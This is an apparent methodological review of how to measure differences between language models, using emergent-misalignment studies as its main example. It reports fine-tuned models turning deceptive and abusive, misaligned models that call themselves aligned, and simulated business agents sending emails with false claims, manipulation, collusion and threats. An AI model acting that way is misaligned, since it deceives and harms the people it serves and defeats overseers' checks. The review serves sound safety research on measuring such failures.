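Raw agreement is misleading for rare categories. Suppose two coders read 200 answers and each marks 20 as "seeks control", but only 12 of those are the same answers. They agree on 184 of 200, or 92%, mostly because they agree about answers that clearly don't belong in the category. Two coders who each marked 10% at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

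κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers should report kappa for each category, because the average can be good even if coders could not apply one category reliably. They should also check it within each model. If coders disagree mainly about one model's answers, the content reported for that model depends on who coded them.

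Language models can do much of the coding, but people still have to check it. To label the topics of their test questions, Domingues and colleagues had GPT-5 choose from fourteen subjects and "other". When its confidence was low, they ran it five times and took the most common label. They then reviewed all 3,202 labels by hand. They also compared candidate judges with human labels for 425 answers, but only one person assigned those labels, working blind, so we don't know how far two people would have agreed. For deception, the behaviour behind most of the large differences between profiles, the two judges' kappas with the human labels were only 0.44 and 0.36.

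To get a measurement floor for the coding, researchers can code two samples from the same model and see how much the shares differ.

### One phenomenon with variants, or two under one name?

When the forms differ between models, a writer has to decide whether a single name still fits. The best evidence comes from trying to separate the forms. If two forms can each occur without the other, or an intervention removes one but not the other, they are probably two phenomena. The writer can reasonably call the forms variants of one phenomenon if they increase together and the same intervention removes them all.

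Betley and colleagues used this reasoning to distinguish emergent misalignment from jailbreaking, in which a model complies with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. They fine-tuned some models to comply with such requests and compared them with models trained on insecure code. The jailbroken models complied but did not become broadly misaligned, while the insecure-code models became broadly misaligned but usually still refused openly harmful requests. Because both groups produced harmful text, a single "harmfulness" rate would have hidden this difference.

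By this standard, EMERGE's profile may contain more than one phenomenon. Its questions about dangerous content and CBRN weapons mostly ask for harmful material directly, so a higher score could mean weaker refusals, which is closer to jailbreaking. Domingues and colleagues also found different results across the three sets of sycophancy questions. Models became more likely to adapt their political answers to the user's stated views (0.248), but no more likely to abandon a correct answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" (0.005).

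The first evidence for a single phenomenon is that the eight behaviours vary together. Domingues and colleagues subtracted each training set's average profile and applied principal component analysis to what remained. The first component explained 77.5% of the variation, and all eight behaviours contributed to it in the same direction. They also calculated the effective number of dimensions, which is 1 if all the behaviours rise and fall together and 8 if they vary independently. It was 1.63, compared with 7.38 when they shuffled the data. However, a shared component would also appear if fine-tuning changed some models more than others, regardless of what the behaviours have in common.

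Interventions provide stronger evidence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of persona directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning, and found that misalignment from four unrelated domains shared them. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered the misalignment rate from 27.7% to 0%. Adding them to the unmodified model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. These results are good evidence of a shared cause, though only in this model.

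In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) extended the case to four open-weight models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in normal models and brought misaligned models back to nearly their original rates.

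Similar features don't prove that the models work the same way internally. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that models with similar directions may still use different network components to produce the behaviour. Even shared components are weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since earlier research found considerable overlap between the components used for different tasks.

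The case for two phenomena comes from Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They fine-tuned one model, Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, on six domains, then tested how the resulting models behaved and described themselves. Some of the models that behaved harmfully also described themselves as misaligned, while others identified as aligned AI systems. A safety check that asks a model about its own values would catch the first kind and miss the second, so a report has to describe them separately even if they turn out to have the same cause.

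Some of the variation may come from the starting model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict its detailed alignment scores afterwards. This would be consistent with a single phenomenon whose form depends on what was already in the model. Some variation may also have no deeper meaning. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, and suggested that part of it may be an artefact.

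Harmful fine-tuning might push the assistant towards a harmful character, or it might damage the model's ability to keep different characters apart. To help settle the matter, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes adding a training objective that preserves this ability and checking whether the assistant still becomes harmful. If it does, the two changes are separable and need separate names.

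Among EMERGE's eight behaviours, deception most deserves its own name. It rose clearly in Gemma-4-31B when almost nothing else did, and it dominates the second component, which explains another 9.8% of the variation. Benign fine-tuning lowered it by 0.114, while the other behaviours hardly moved. The questions may be the reason, since they pressure the model to deny a fact, and unmodified models already did so 40% to 70% of the time. Nobody has tested whether removing the shared persona directions would also remove the rise in deception. Until someone does, "emergent misalignment" is a reasonable name for the group, provided that researchers report deception separately.

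## Which models should be tested, and how much evidence does each add?

A study should include models that differ from one another, because a model closely related to one already tested adds little new evidence. Testing five versions of Llama, for example, can show only what is typical of Llama. Models from other developers usually add more, but they aren't fully independent evidence, since most developers train on much of the same text.

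### Which models is the claim about?

The reference population is the set of all models a claim is about, whether or not anyone has tested them. *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization* (Elangovan, He and colleagues, 2023) borrows the idea from medicine, where researchers define a population's boundary before generalising from a sample. In a drug trial, the population might be everyone with a particular disease. "Modern language models" is too vague a population, because people would disagree about which models belong to it. A more precise one is "post-trained open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion weights, released between January 2025 and June 2026".

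Survey researchers often draw people at random from a sampling frame, which is a list of everyone in the population. No such list exists for language models, partly because companies don't publish the models they keep for internal use. The closest thing is Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) reported that the site gained a few hundred language models a day, and that most new models build on existing ones. A random draw from the site would therefore contain many variants of a few popular models and none of the leading closed ones. It would also give a student's experimental model the same weight as a model with millions of users.

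A researcher can get a sampling frame by choosing a smaller population, such as every post-trained model on one leaderboard on a given day. If the researcher draws models from it at random, the statistical bounds on the share of models with an effect apply only to that population, but they hold even if many of its models are related.

### Convenience samples and planned comparisons

Most researchers test the models they can easily run, which statisticians call a convenience sample. This is fine for claims about those models, but it makes it hard to explain why they differ. In the misalignment study by Domingues and colleagues, the two newest models shifted least, but one of them also had an unusual architecture, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to their age.

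A planned comparison changes one property and keeps the others as similar as possible.

| Property | Models to compare | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Small and large models from one release, such as Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B | Details of how the developer trained each size |
| Post-training | A base model and the chat model made from it | The format of the prompts |
| Release date | Successive versions of similar size from one developer | Data, architecture and post-training |
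| Family | Models of similar size and date from several developers | Everything the developers do differently |

Researchers can study several properties at once by testing every combination of them. Two families, two sizes and two stages of training (base and post-trained) make eight models. Each comparison then uses all eight models, such as the four small ones against the four large ones, or the four base models against the four post-trained ones. Researchers can also check whether size has the same effect in both families. If all the small models were Qwens and all the large ones Llamas, no later analysis could separate the effect of size from that of family. With only two families, though, the results are weak evidence about other families.

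### Why studies of activations favour open models

Researchers can't get activations from closed models, so almost all representational findings come from open-weight models. This matters partly because open models are not good substitutes for the most capable closed ones, often called frontier models.

The models that researchers can most easily examine internally may make different mistakes from the models most people use. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to judge which of two answers was better and recorded which judgements each model got wrong. On one dataset, the mistakes of frontier models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.07 between a frontier model and an open-weight one. The open-weight models were small and fairly old, with nine billion weights or fewer, so size or age may explain the gap.

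Lu and colleagues found the Assistant Axis in three models with 27 to 70 billion weights, so the natural reference population is open-weight chat models of roughly that size. Researchers can test whether closed models behave as the axis would predict, but they can't check whether those models contain it.

### How alike are different models?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how alike two models are by taking the questions both got wrong and calculating how often their wrong answers matched. Two good models agree on many questions simply because both answer correctly, but if they often give the same wrong answer, they probably have something else in common.

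The study used the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong on Hugging Face, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Helm, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions in 1,800 pairs, and the differences between their ratings and human ratings were also strongly correlated across models.

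A regression then estimated what made some pairs agree more often than others. On Hugging Face, having the same developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same base architecture raised it by 7.6. On Helm, having the same developer added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered much more there, with two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreeing 13.5 points more often than two average models. Kim and colleagues could test the effect of architecture only on Hugging Face, because many developers of closed models don't disclose it.

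Models from different companies may not be independent. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

Some of the agreement may not come from shared origins. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so good models might choose them independently. An error in the answer key would also produce agreement on answers marked wrong, particularly among accurate models, which make few real mistakes.

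### Inferring ancestry from outputs

Developers don't always say which existing model they started from, so Yax and colleagues developed PhyloLM to infer it. They adapted a method from population genetics that compares how common each variant of a gene is in different populations. In PhyloLM, the opening of a text corresponds to a gene, and the possible continuations correspond to its variants.

Yax and colleagues took 128 short openings from a collection of mathematical writing and had each model continue each one 32 times. They compared only the first four characters of each continuation, because models split words into tokens differently. If P and Q are the shares of each continuation in two models, the similarity is:

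S = ΣPQ / √(ΣP² × ΣQ²)

The sums run over every opening and every continuation. Suppose there is only one opening. One model continues it with "blue" 75% of the time and "grey" 25% of the time, and the other does the reverse. Their similarity is 0.375/0.625, or 0.6. Scores range from 0 for models with no continuations in common to 1 for identical models. Yax and colleagues convert the similarities into distances and use a standard algorithm to build a family tree from them.

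For five models in the Mistral family with a published history, the method recovered the correct tree. In a set of 111 open and 45 closed models, it also grouped most of the others with their own families. When Yax and colleagues used the distances between models to predict benchmark scores for families left out of the fitting, the predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.68 on average.

Similar output doesn't prove descent. OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models ended up close together, probably because their training data came partly from the same archive of web pages. Whether models are similar because of descent or shared data hardly matters when deciding how much evidence each one adds, since shared data also makes models less independent. The hidden text that chat products add to the prompt is a more serious problem, because it changes the continuations. The tree also puts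 every model at the tip of a branch, even if it is the ancestor of another model in the sample. *LLM DNA* (2025) later built a tree from a different measure of similarity and recovered the order of successive Llama versions.

### The effective number of models

Suppose a study measures an effect in n models, the effects have variance σ², and every pair has a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is then:

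(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With independent models, the second factor would be 1. The effective sample size is the number of independent models whose average would be equally precise:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Twelve models correlated at 0.5 count as 12/6.5, or about 1.85, independent models. Three models correlated at 0.1 count as 3/1.2, or 2.5, so the smaller study provides more evidence. As the number of models grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand models would count as fewer than two independent ones.

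Asking the same model again adds the least evidence. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten repeated ratings from the same model were worth 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark.

Most published estimates for different models come from panels of judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another. The other rows are from Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

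| Panel | Models | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli's panel | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Five small open-weight models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| All eleven | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Three frontier models from three companies provided about half as much evidence as five small open models. Adding the open models to the six frontier models doubled the effective number of models, which is a good reason to test a mix of very different kinds.

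These numbers don't transfer directly to other studies. Judges on a panel are supposed to find the right answer, so a mistake they all share is a fault, whereas a study of how models behave is looking for tendencies that all models share. The evidence in such a study is weaker only if the tested models resemble each other more than two random members of the reference population would. The ρ in the formula therefore has to describe the measured effects, and three frontier models won't always count as 1.4.

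If models resemble each other only within families, ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between families. For example, if family averages have a standard deviation of 6 points and models within a family have a standard deviation of 8 points, ρ is 36/(36 + 64), or 0.36.

| Sample | Effective number |
|---|---|
| Twelve models from one family | 2.4 |
| Four models, one from each of four families | 4.0 |
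| Twelve models, three from each of four families | 7.0 |

Relatives do add something, but spreading the same twelve models over four families almost triples their value.

### What biologists do about relatives

Biologists have the same problem when they compare species. Joseph Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, explained that forty species are not forty independent observations if they belong to two groups of close relatives. Suppose the ancestor of one group happened to be large and long-lived. Its descendants probably would be too, and a graph of all forty species would seem to show that size and lifespan go together, even though most of the evidence came from a single ancestor.

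Felsenstein's solution was to compare related species. The difference between two sister species reflects only what happened after they separated, so differences from separate parts of the tree are independent if his assumptions about evolution hold. Researchers studying post-training in language models can similarly subtract each base model's score from that of its post-trained version, using one difference per model family. This largely cancels out whatever the two versions inherited from pre-training.

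*Computational Typology* (2025) describes two ways linguists account for relatedness between languages. The simpler one gives each family its own random intercept in a mixed model. To study an effect, the mixed model would also need a random slope for each family. This method treats all members of a family as equally related, although Llama 3.1 is presumably closer to Llama 3.3 than to Llama 2. The other method uses the whole family tree, including branch lengths, but linguists often lack those lengths and have no tree that joins separate families.

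PhyloLM can supply distances between any two language models. But a family tree built from those distances cannot show that a model has two parents, which happens when a developer merges two models or trains one on another's answers.

### A case where family seemed not to matter

One study appears to contradict the advice to test models from several families. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) analysed 20 simulations in which models ran competing vending-machine businesses for a year. Thirteen frontier models took part, typically four at a time, and sent each other 2,583 emails. Li and colleagues counted an email as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. Overall, 12.6% of emails were misaligned, and rates for individual models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%.

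| Family | Models | Average rate | Standard deviation between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 15.24% | 12.67 points |
| OpenAI | 3 | 11.19% | 12.82 points |
| Google | 4 | 11.86% | 4.62 points |

The standard deviation of the rates within model families averaged 10.04 points, while the standard deviation of the three family averages was only 2.17 points. Li and colleagues conclude that family is not the main source of variation in the rates.

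But this compares the spread of single models with the spread of family averages, and averages always vary less. Even if the developer made no difference, the three family averages would be expected to have a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, because each family contains a few very different models. Without any family effect, the ratio would therefore be almost two to one, compared with the 4.6 to one that Li and colleagues report.

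The observed 2.17 is lower than 5.5, but that could easily be luck. With only three families, the averages would be this close together roughly one time in seven if family had no effect. By a rough calculation, the true standard deviation between families could still be as high as about 8 points. The data are about equally consistent with family having no effect and with it mattering almost as much as version.

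Small samples also inflate the spread within families. The number of emails per model ranged from 21 to 469. At a true rate of 12.6%, the standard error would be 7.2 points with 21 emails and 1.5 points with 469. With the average of about 200 emails, it would be 2.4 points, which explains very little of a 10-point spread.

However, that assumes the emails are independent, and emails from the same simulation probably aren't. Li and colleagues' interval for the overall rate accounts for this, and is about three times as wide as it would be if the emails were independent. If the standard errors for single models were also three times as large, the true spread within families would be closer to 7 or 8 points than to 10.

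Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, 38.1%. Without it, Anthropic's average would fall to about 10%, below the averages of the other two companies.

The study is still good evidence that versions from one developer can behave very differently, so testing one Claude model isn't enough to report a result for Claude in general. It doesn't show that researchers can ignore family when choosing a sample. The importance of family may also depend on what a study measures. Hossain and colleagues predicted in advance that judges from the same family would make more similar mistakes. On one dataset the correlation was 0.19 higher within families, but on another it was 0.08 lower.

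### Different training runs of one design

Two networks with the same design and data can differ because of the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed how much the seed can matter. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier.

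On the standard test, all 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0%, for versions that always labeled the second sentence as implied, to 66%. A researcher who trained only one version could have reached almost any conclusion about whether BERT understands word order.

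These versions all started from the same pre-trained weights, but later researchers repeated the pre-training as well. MultiBERTs has 25 versions of BERT, and *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added enough new runs of Pythia to give ten for each of five small sizes. Average accuracy was similar across seeds, but agreement on individual answers was only moderate (kappa about 0.5). Two of the ten runs at the largest size were clear outliers, with sudden jumps in error during training.

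A difference between one Qwen model and one Llama model may partly reflect random variation between training runs. Few people can afford to pre-train a large model ten times, but researchers who fine-tune models themselves can repeat the fine-tuning.

Extra seeds add less evidence than extra designs for a claim about models in general. Suppose the true effect has a standard deviation of 5 points between designs and 3 points between runs of one design, and a team can do eight runs. Running eight designs once each gives an average with a standard error of 2.1 points, compared with 3.7 points for two designs with four runs each. The team should usually choose more designs, then repeat two or three of them to find out how much the runs vary.

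### Reporting every model tried

A well-chosen sample loses its value if researchers report only the models that showed the effect. Suppose the measured effects in ten models average zero, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The three largest effects will average about 5.3 points, all in the same direction. A paper that reports only those three would seem to show a consistent finding, and readers could not tell that the other seven models were left out.

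Selection is often less deliberate than that. A team might drop a model because its answers are hard to parse, decide that a method needs adjusting for the one model where it fails, or try models one by one and stop after three successes. Each decision can seem reasonable, but together they remove the exceptions that a cross-model study is supposed to find.

The team should settle on a list of models before collecting any results. The list should give each model's exact version, the reason for including it, and the conditions for excluding it, such as more than 10% unreadable answers. The final report should account for every model on the list and any others tried in a pilot. If an important model comes out during the study, the team can add it but should label it as a later addition.

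Li and colleagues did the last part of this well. They explained that they left Claude Sonnet 4.6 out of their comparison between competing and working alone because it had no solo run. That model also had the highest misalignment rate, so leaving it out without an explanation would have given readers good reason to be suspicious.

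## When is a difference between models only a difference in measurement?

A difference between models is only a difference in measurement if the same procedure worked differently in each model and the difference disappears once researchers correct for that. The training may have worked in one model but not in another, or the scoring may have discarded more of one model's answers. Researchers can check for both problems, and most of the checks take little work compared with the study itself.

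### Did the training work in every model?

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models with the same recipe, and Qwen3.8-27B's rate of bad behaviour barely changed, going from 13.5% to 13.7%. This model may resist emergent misalignment, or the training may not have taught it much. Anyone choosing a model to fine-tune would need to know which explanation is right.

Domingues and colleagues suggest that the reason may be the limited reach of the weights they added, using a method called LoRA. These weights covered the attention components in only 16 of this model's 64 layers. The other 48 layers move information between tokens with a state-space component, which the added weights did not cover. The weights did cover the feed-forward part of every layer, which processes each token separately.

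They think a training fault is unlikely, because the training converged and the added weights were active during testing. But training can converge before a model has learned to give bad advice, and active weights may have little effect. A better test is what psychologists call a manipulation check, which checks that a treatment had its immediate intended effect. In a study of how anger affects judgement, for example, psychologists first confirm that the participants became angry. Here, the researchers would ask each fine-tuned model new questions on the training topic, such as medicine, and count the bad answers.

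| Does the model give bad answers on the training topic? | Did its behaviour on other topics get worse? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Emergent misalignment |
| Yes | No | The model resists it |
| No | No | The treatment did not take |
| No | Yes | General damage, or a fault in one of the tests |

Two of EMERGE's training sets directly teach sycophancy and hallucination, and the benchmark reports the taught behaviour separately from the others. If Qwen3.8-27B became sycophantic after sycophancy training but otherwise stayed the same, that would be evidence of resistance. If it did not even become sycophantic, the lack of change in its other behaviours would not be evidence for or against resistance.

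Judging by other measurements, the treatment may have been weak in Qwen3.8-27B. Its share of coherent answers fell by only 0.1 percentage points, compared with 11 to 27 points in six other models, and its refusal rate and general ability barely changed. This isn't conclusive, since the share fell by less than one point in Gemma-4-31B, which still became more deceptive.

LoRA's limited reach may not be the full explanation, though. In *An Emergent Mirage*, a single LoRA adapter of the smallest possible size was enough to misalign Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, although with a higher learning rate and a much larger scaling factor. One way to test the explanation is to extend the training to the 48 untouched state-space components. Another is to train only the attention components in a quarter of the layers of a susceptible model, such as Llama-3.3-70B. If Llama then no longer became misaligned, the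 explanation would look much stronger.

A treatment that works on every model may still affect some more strongly than others. Zhang and colleagues trained several Qwen models and Phi-4 on narrow harmful datasets and recorded the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the training answers. In most cases, misalignment rose as the loss fell. Two models trained for the same number of steps can therefore receive different doses. Loss is a poor way to match models from different families, because their tokenizers split the same text differently. It is better to train each model until it gives bad advice on, say, 80% of new questions from the training topic, and then compare the models' behaviour on other topics.

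### What one training run per dataset leaves out

EMERGE has only one training run per model and dataset, so its intervals reflect only the choice of test questions. Domingues and colleagues acknowledge that the true uncertainty is larger. For Gemma-3-12B, the interval for the overall score runs from 0.213 to 0.225, which excludes Qwen3-8B's score of 0.236.

Suppose the score for a single dataset varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. Averaging over thirteen datasets reduces that to about 0.014, and the interval for Gemma-3-12B becomes roughly 0.19 to 0.25. This interval includes the scores of both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, so the order of the middle four models could easily change in a second round of training.

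Each misaligned version and its benign control were trained with the same random seed, so Domingues and colleagues conclude that training randomness can't explain a difference between the two. But the same seed can affect training differently when the training answers differ, so a single pair of runs doesn't show how much of the difference is due to chance.

### Details of the prompts and the training data

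A model can fail a multiple-choice test because it writes "probably the second one" when the scoring program expects a letter. Format also matters for open-ended answers. Dickson's *The Devil in the Details* (2025) examined format and coherence in open-weight models. According to Domingues and colleagues, it showed that the reported misalignment rate depends heavily on the response format. Betley and colleagues had already found higher rates when they asked for answers as Python code.

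A format distorts a comparison between models only when it raises some models' rates more than others'. If model A has a rate of 5% in ordinary prose and 10% in code, while model B has 8% and 9%, B looks worse in prose and A looks worse in code. Researchers should therefore test every model in at least two formats and report whether the ranking changes.

Training data can cause a similar problem. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* trained a model alternately on harmful and safe answers to the same 6,000 finance questions. After a harmful phase, about 40 safe examples were enough to sharply reduce the misalignment rate. A second harmful phase did not bring it back up, so the model seemed to have become resistant to harmful training.

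The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and harmful training could misalign the model again. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

This happened in one model, but the same artefact could make two models appear to differ. If one team repairs Llama with long answers and another repairs Qwen with short ones, Llama may seem easier to repair. Teams can avoid this by using the same data for every model and matching the harmful and safe answers for length.

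### Judges and thresholds

Most studies of emergent misalignment use a second model to score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and count scores below 30 as misaligned. Gupta and colleagues checked how much such choices matter by scoring the same answers in several ways. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular tastes in art and music, and another on harmless answers with a scatological theme, such as facts about manure. Each copy answered each of eight questions 150 times.

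| Judge and rule | Unpopular tastes | Scatological answers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, below 30 | 3.7% | 3.2% | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, weighted score | 5.9% | 4.5% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o mini, 30 or below | 9.6% | 6.8% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5 mini, below 30 | 8.0% | 5.2% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5 mini, 30 or below | 12.9% | 7.2% | 5.7 |

The boundary matters because judges tend to give round scores. For a third model, which an earlier study had trained on legal advice, the rate was 26.9% if a score of exactly 30 counted as aligned and 42.0% if it counted as misaligned, so about 15% of the answers had scored exactly 30. The weighted score averages the scores the judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities, so it is rarely a whole number. It gave a rate of 32.7% under either rule.

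Gupta and colleagues recommend weighted scores and advise readers to treat misalignment rates as relative rather than absolute. But relative comparisons can also mislead. In the table, the order of the two versions never changes, but the gap between them grows tenfold. If the answers were independent, the smallest gap could easily be due to chance, while the largest would be strong evidence of a real difference.

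EMERGE uses weighted scores from two judges, and Domingues and colleagues also ranked their models under fifteen combinations of alignment and coherence thresholds. Any study that ranks models should do something similar.

A judge can also be more accurate for one model than for another. Suppose 10% of the answers from each of two models are truly misaligned, and the judge catches 90% of those. It wrongly flags 2% of the good answers from the first model and 8% from the second, perhaps because the second model's answers are often sarcastic. The reported rates will be 10.8% and 16.2%, although the models are equally misaligned. An overall figure for agreement with human raters would not reveal this. People need to label a sample of answers from each model, and the report should give the judge's error rates for each model.

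### Answers missing from the count

Studies usually leave incoherent answers out of the misalignment rate, since nonsense is not evidence of bad intentions. In the experiment with harmless training data, the version with unpopular tastes gave 918 coherent answers out of 1,200, and the scatological version gave 1,039 out of 1,200. By the weighted score, 54 and 47 of these were misaligned. That is 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers, but 4.5% and 3.9% of all answers, so more than half of the gap between the two versions comes from excluding incoherent answers.

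Qwen3-8B had the largest loss of coherence in EMERGE, at 26.5 points, so at most 73.5% of its answers were still coherent after fine-tuning. About 30% of its coherent answers were discriminatory. If the loss was similar on the questions used to measure discrimination, the rate among all answers to them could be from 22%, if none of the incoherent answers were discriminatory, to 49%, if all of them were.

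Refusals raise a similar problem. EMERGE counts them as good answers for behaviours such as abusive content, but excludes them for behaviours such as hallucination, because a refusal contains nothing to compare with the correct answer. A model that answers 100 questions and makes up facts in 20 of them has a hallucination rate of 20%. A model that refuses 40 of the same questions and makes up facts in 12 of the other 60 also has a rate of 20%, although it gives users fewer false answers.

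Neither denominator is right for every purpose. If a report gives the number of good, bad, refused and incoherent answers for each model, readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

### Loss of ability

A fine-tuned model may give false answers because it has become less capable. To check for this, Domingues and colleagues tested each model on science questions, school mathematics and instruction following, before and after fine-tuning. The average score on these tests fell by 6.7 points for Ministral-3-14B and 5.9 for Gemma-3-4B, and changed by less than 2 points for the others. Since Ministral also had the highest misalignment score, they warn that part of that score may reflect lost capability.

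Lost ability probably doesn't explain much of Ministral's misalignment score. Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much ability, but its misalignment score was less than half of Ministral's. Ministral also became much more abusive, and forgetting facts does not explain why a model would start insulting people. Lost ability is a greater concern for Ministral's hallucination score. Researchers could ask for each fact again in a neutral question, and count the original error as misalignment only if the model answers that question correctly.

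### Units and ceilings

The choice of unit can change the size or even the direction of a difference. In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026) asked five models 68 questions about ethics, culture, health and social life. They asked each question in English and Norwegian, and requested answers in both languages.

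When the question was in English, answers in Norwegian averaged 204 words, 52% fewer than the 428 for answers in English. Measured in tokens, the Norwegian answers were only 25% shorter (460 against 614). Many compounds are single words in Norwegian, which lowers the word count, and tokenizers designed mainly for English split Norwegian words into more pieces, which raises the token count.

The number of characters, which neither quirk affects much, fell by 54%, so a Norwegian reader did get less than half as much text. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that part of the 52% comes from the tokenizer, but that treats tokens as the true measure of length. Tokens are the right unit for someone paying for the answers, while words or characters are better for someone reading them.

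Whether answers were longer in all-Norwegian or all-English conversations depends on the unit of length. The Norwegian answers were 19% shorter in words but 31% longer in tokens. Comparing answers in the same language avoids this problem. Norwegian answers to English questions were 41% shorter in words and 43% shorter in tokens than Norwegian answers to Norwegian questions.

However, the language of the question may not be the cause. The prompt included an instruction such as "answer in Norwegian" only when the question and answer languages differed. Each condition with an instruction produced shorter answers than either condition without one, so the instruction may have shortened the answers. Nguyen and colleagues point out this flaw. Adding "answer in English" to the all-English prompts, and its equivalent to the all-Norwegian ones, would fix it.

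The study also limited answers to 1,000 tokens for three of the models and 2,000 for Claude. For those three models, the limit allowed about 700 words of English but only about 430 of Norwegian. Of the 110 answers that ended without final punctuation, 58 came from the all-Norwegian condition, so the average for that condition is probably too low. Before comparing averages, researchers should count how many answers from each model reached the limit. The same check works for a test on which several models score close to 100%.

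### How steady outputs inflate standardised effects

Nguyen and colleagues also report the shortening as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the conditions. The table covers questions asked in English. The last column is calculated from the published averages and values of d.

| Model | Words in English | Words in Norwegian | Reduction | Cohen's d | Implied standard deviation |
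|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 543 | 157 | 385 words (71%) | 4.42 | 87 words |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 441 | 175 | 266 words (60%) | 3.11 | 85 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 661 | 346 | 316 words (48%) | 2.18 | 145 words |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 171 | 126 | 45 words (26%) | 1.52 | 29 words |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 324 | 214 | 111 words (34%) | 0.78 | 142 words |

Claude cut fewer than half as many words from its answers as Phi-4 did, and a smaller percentage, but its d is almost twice as large because its answers were all about the same length. With Phi-4's standard deviation, Claude's d would be 0.32.

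Phi-4 has the smallest effect in terms of d, but Claude has the smallest in words and in percentages. This matters because Nguyen and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings taught models to be wordy in English, and they point out that Phi-4, which probably had less of that training, has the smallest effect.

Low variance can also come from the study design. Averaging several answers to each question, or lowering the temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is), usually reduces the standard deviation and so increases d, even if the averages stay the same. When comparing models, it is safer to report the difference in ordinary units or divide every model's difference by the same standard deviation.

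### What survives of emergent misalignment

The two critiques that report experiments on harmless or mismatched data cast doubt on different parts of the finding. *An Emergent Mirage* reproduced emergent misalignment, so it is mainly evidence against claims about how quickly models recover. Gupta and colleagues raise a more basic problem, because training on their harmless datasets produced misalignment rates of about 5%, close to the 4% that an earlier study found after training on malicious code. So a low rate doesn't show that the harmful content of the training data was responsible.

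Zhang and colleagues found something similar with human-written answers to chemistry questions. Even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted ones caused more.

The strongest evidence against a measurement error is that seven of EMERGE's eight models became misaligned after harmful training, while the benign controls on average did not. Other researchers have produced the effect by training models on incorrect advice and by rewarding them for cheating on harmless tasks. A single faulty judge or badly matched dataset is unlikely to explain all of these results.

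It is therefore well established that the effect occurs, but its size is much less certain. Changing the judge and the boundary multiplied the rate by up to 3.5 on identical answers. Ministral's score is seven times Gemma-4-31B's, a gap that is probably too large for the judges alone to explain. The gap between Qwen3-8B (0.236) and Gemma-3-12B (0.220) could easily come from the measurement.

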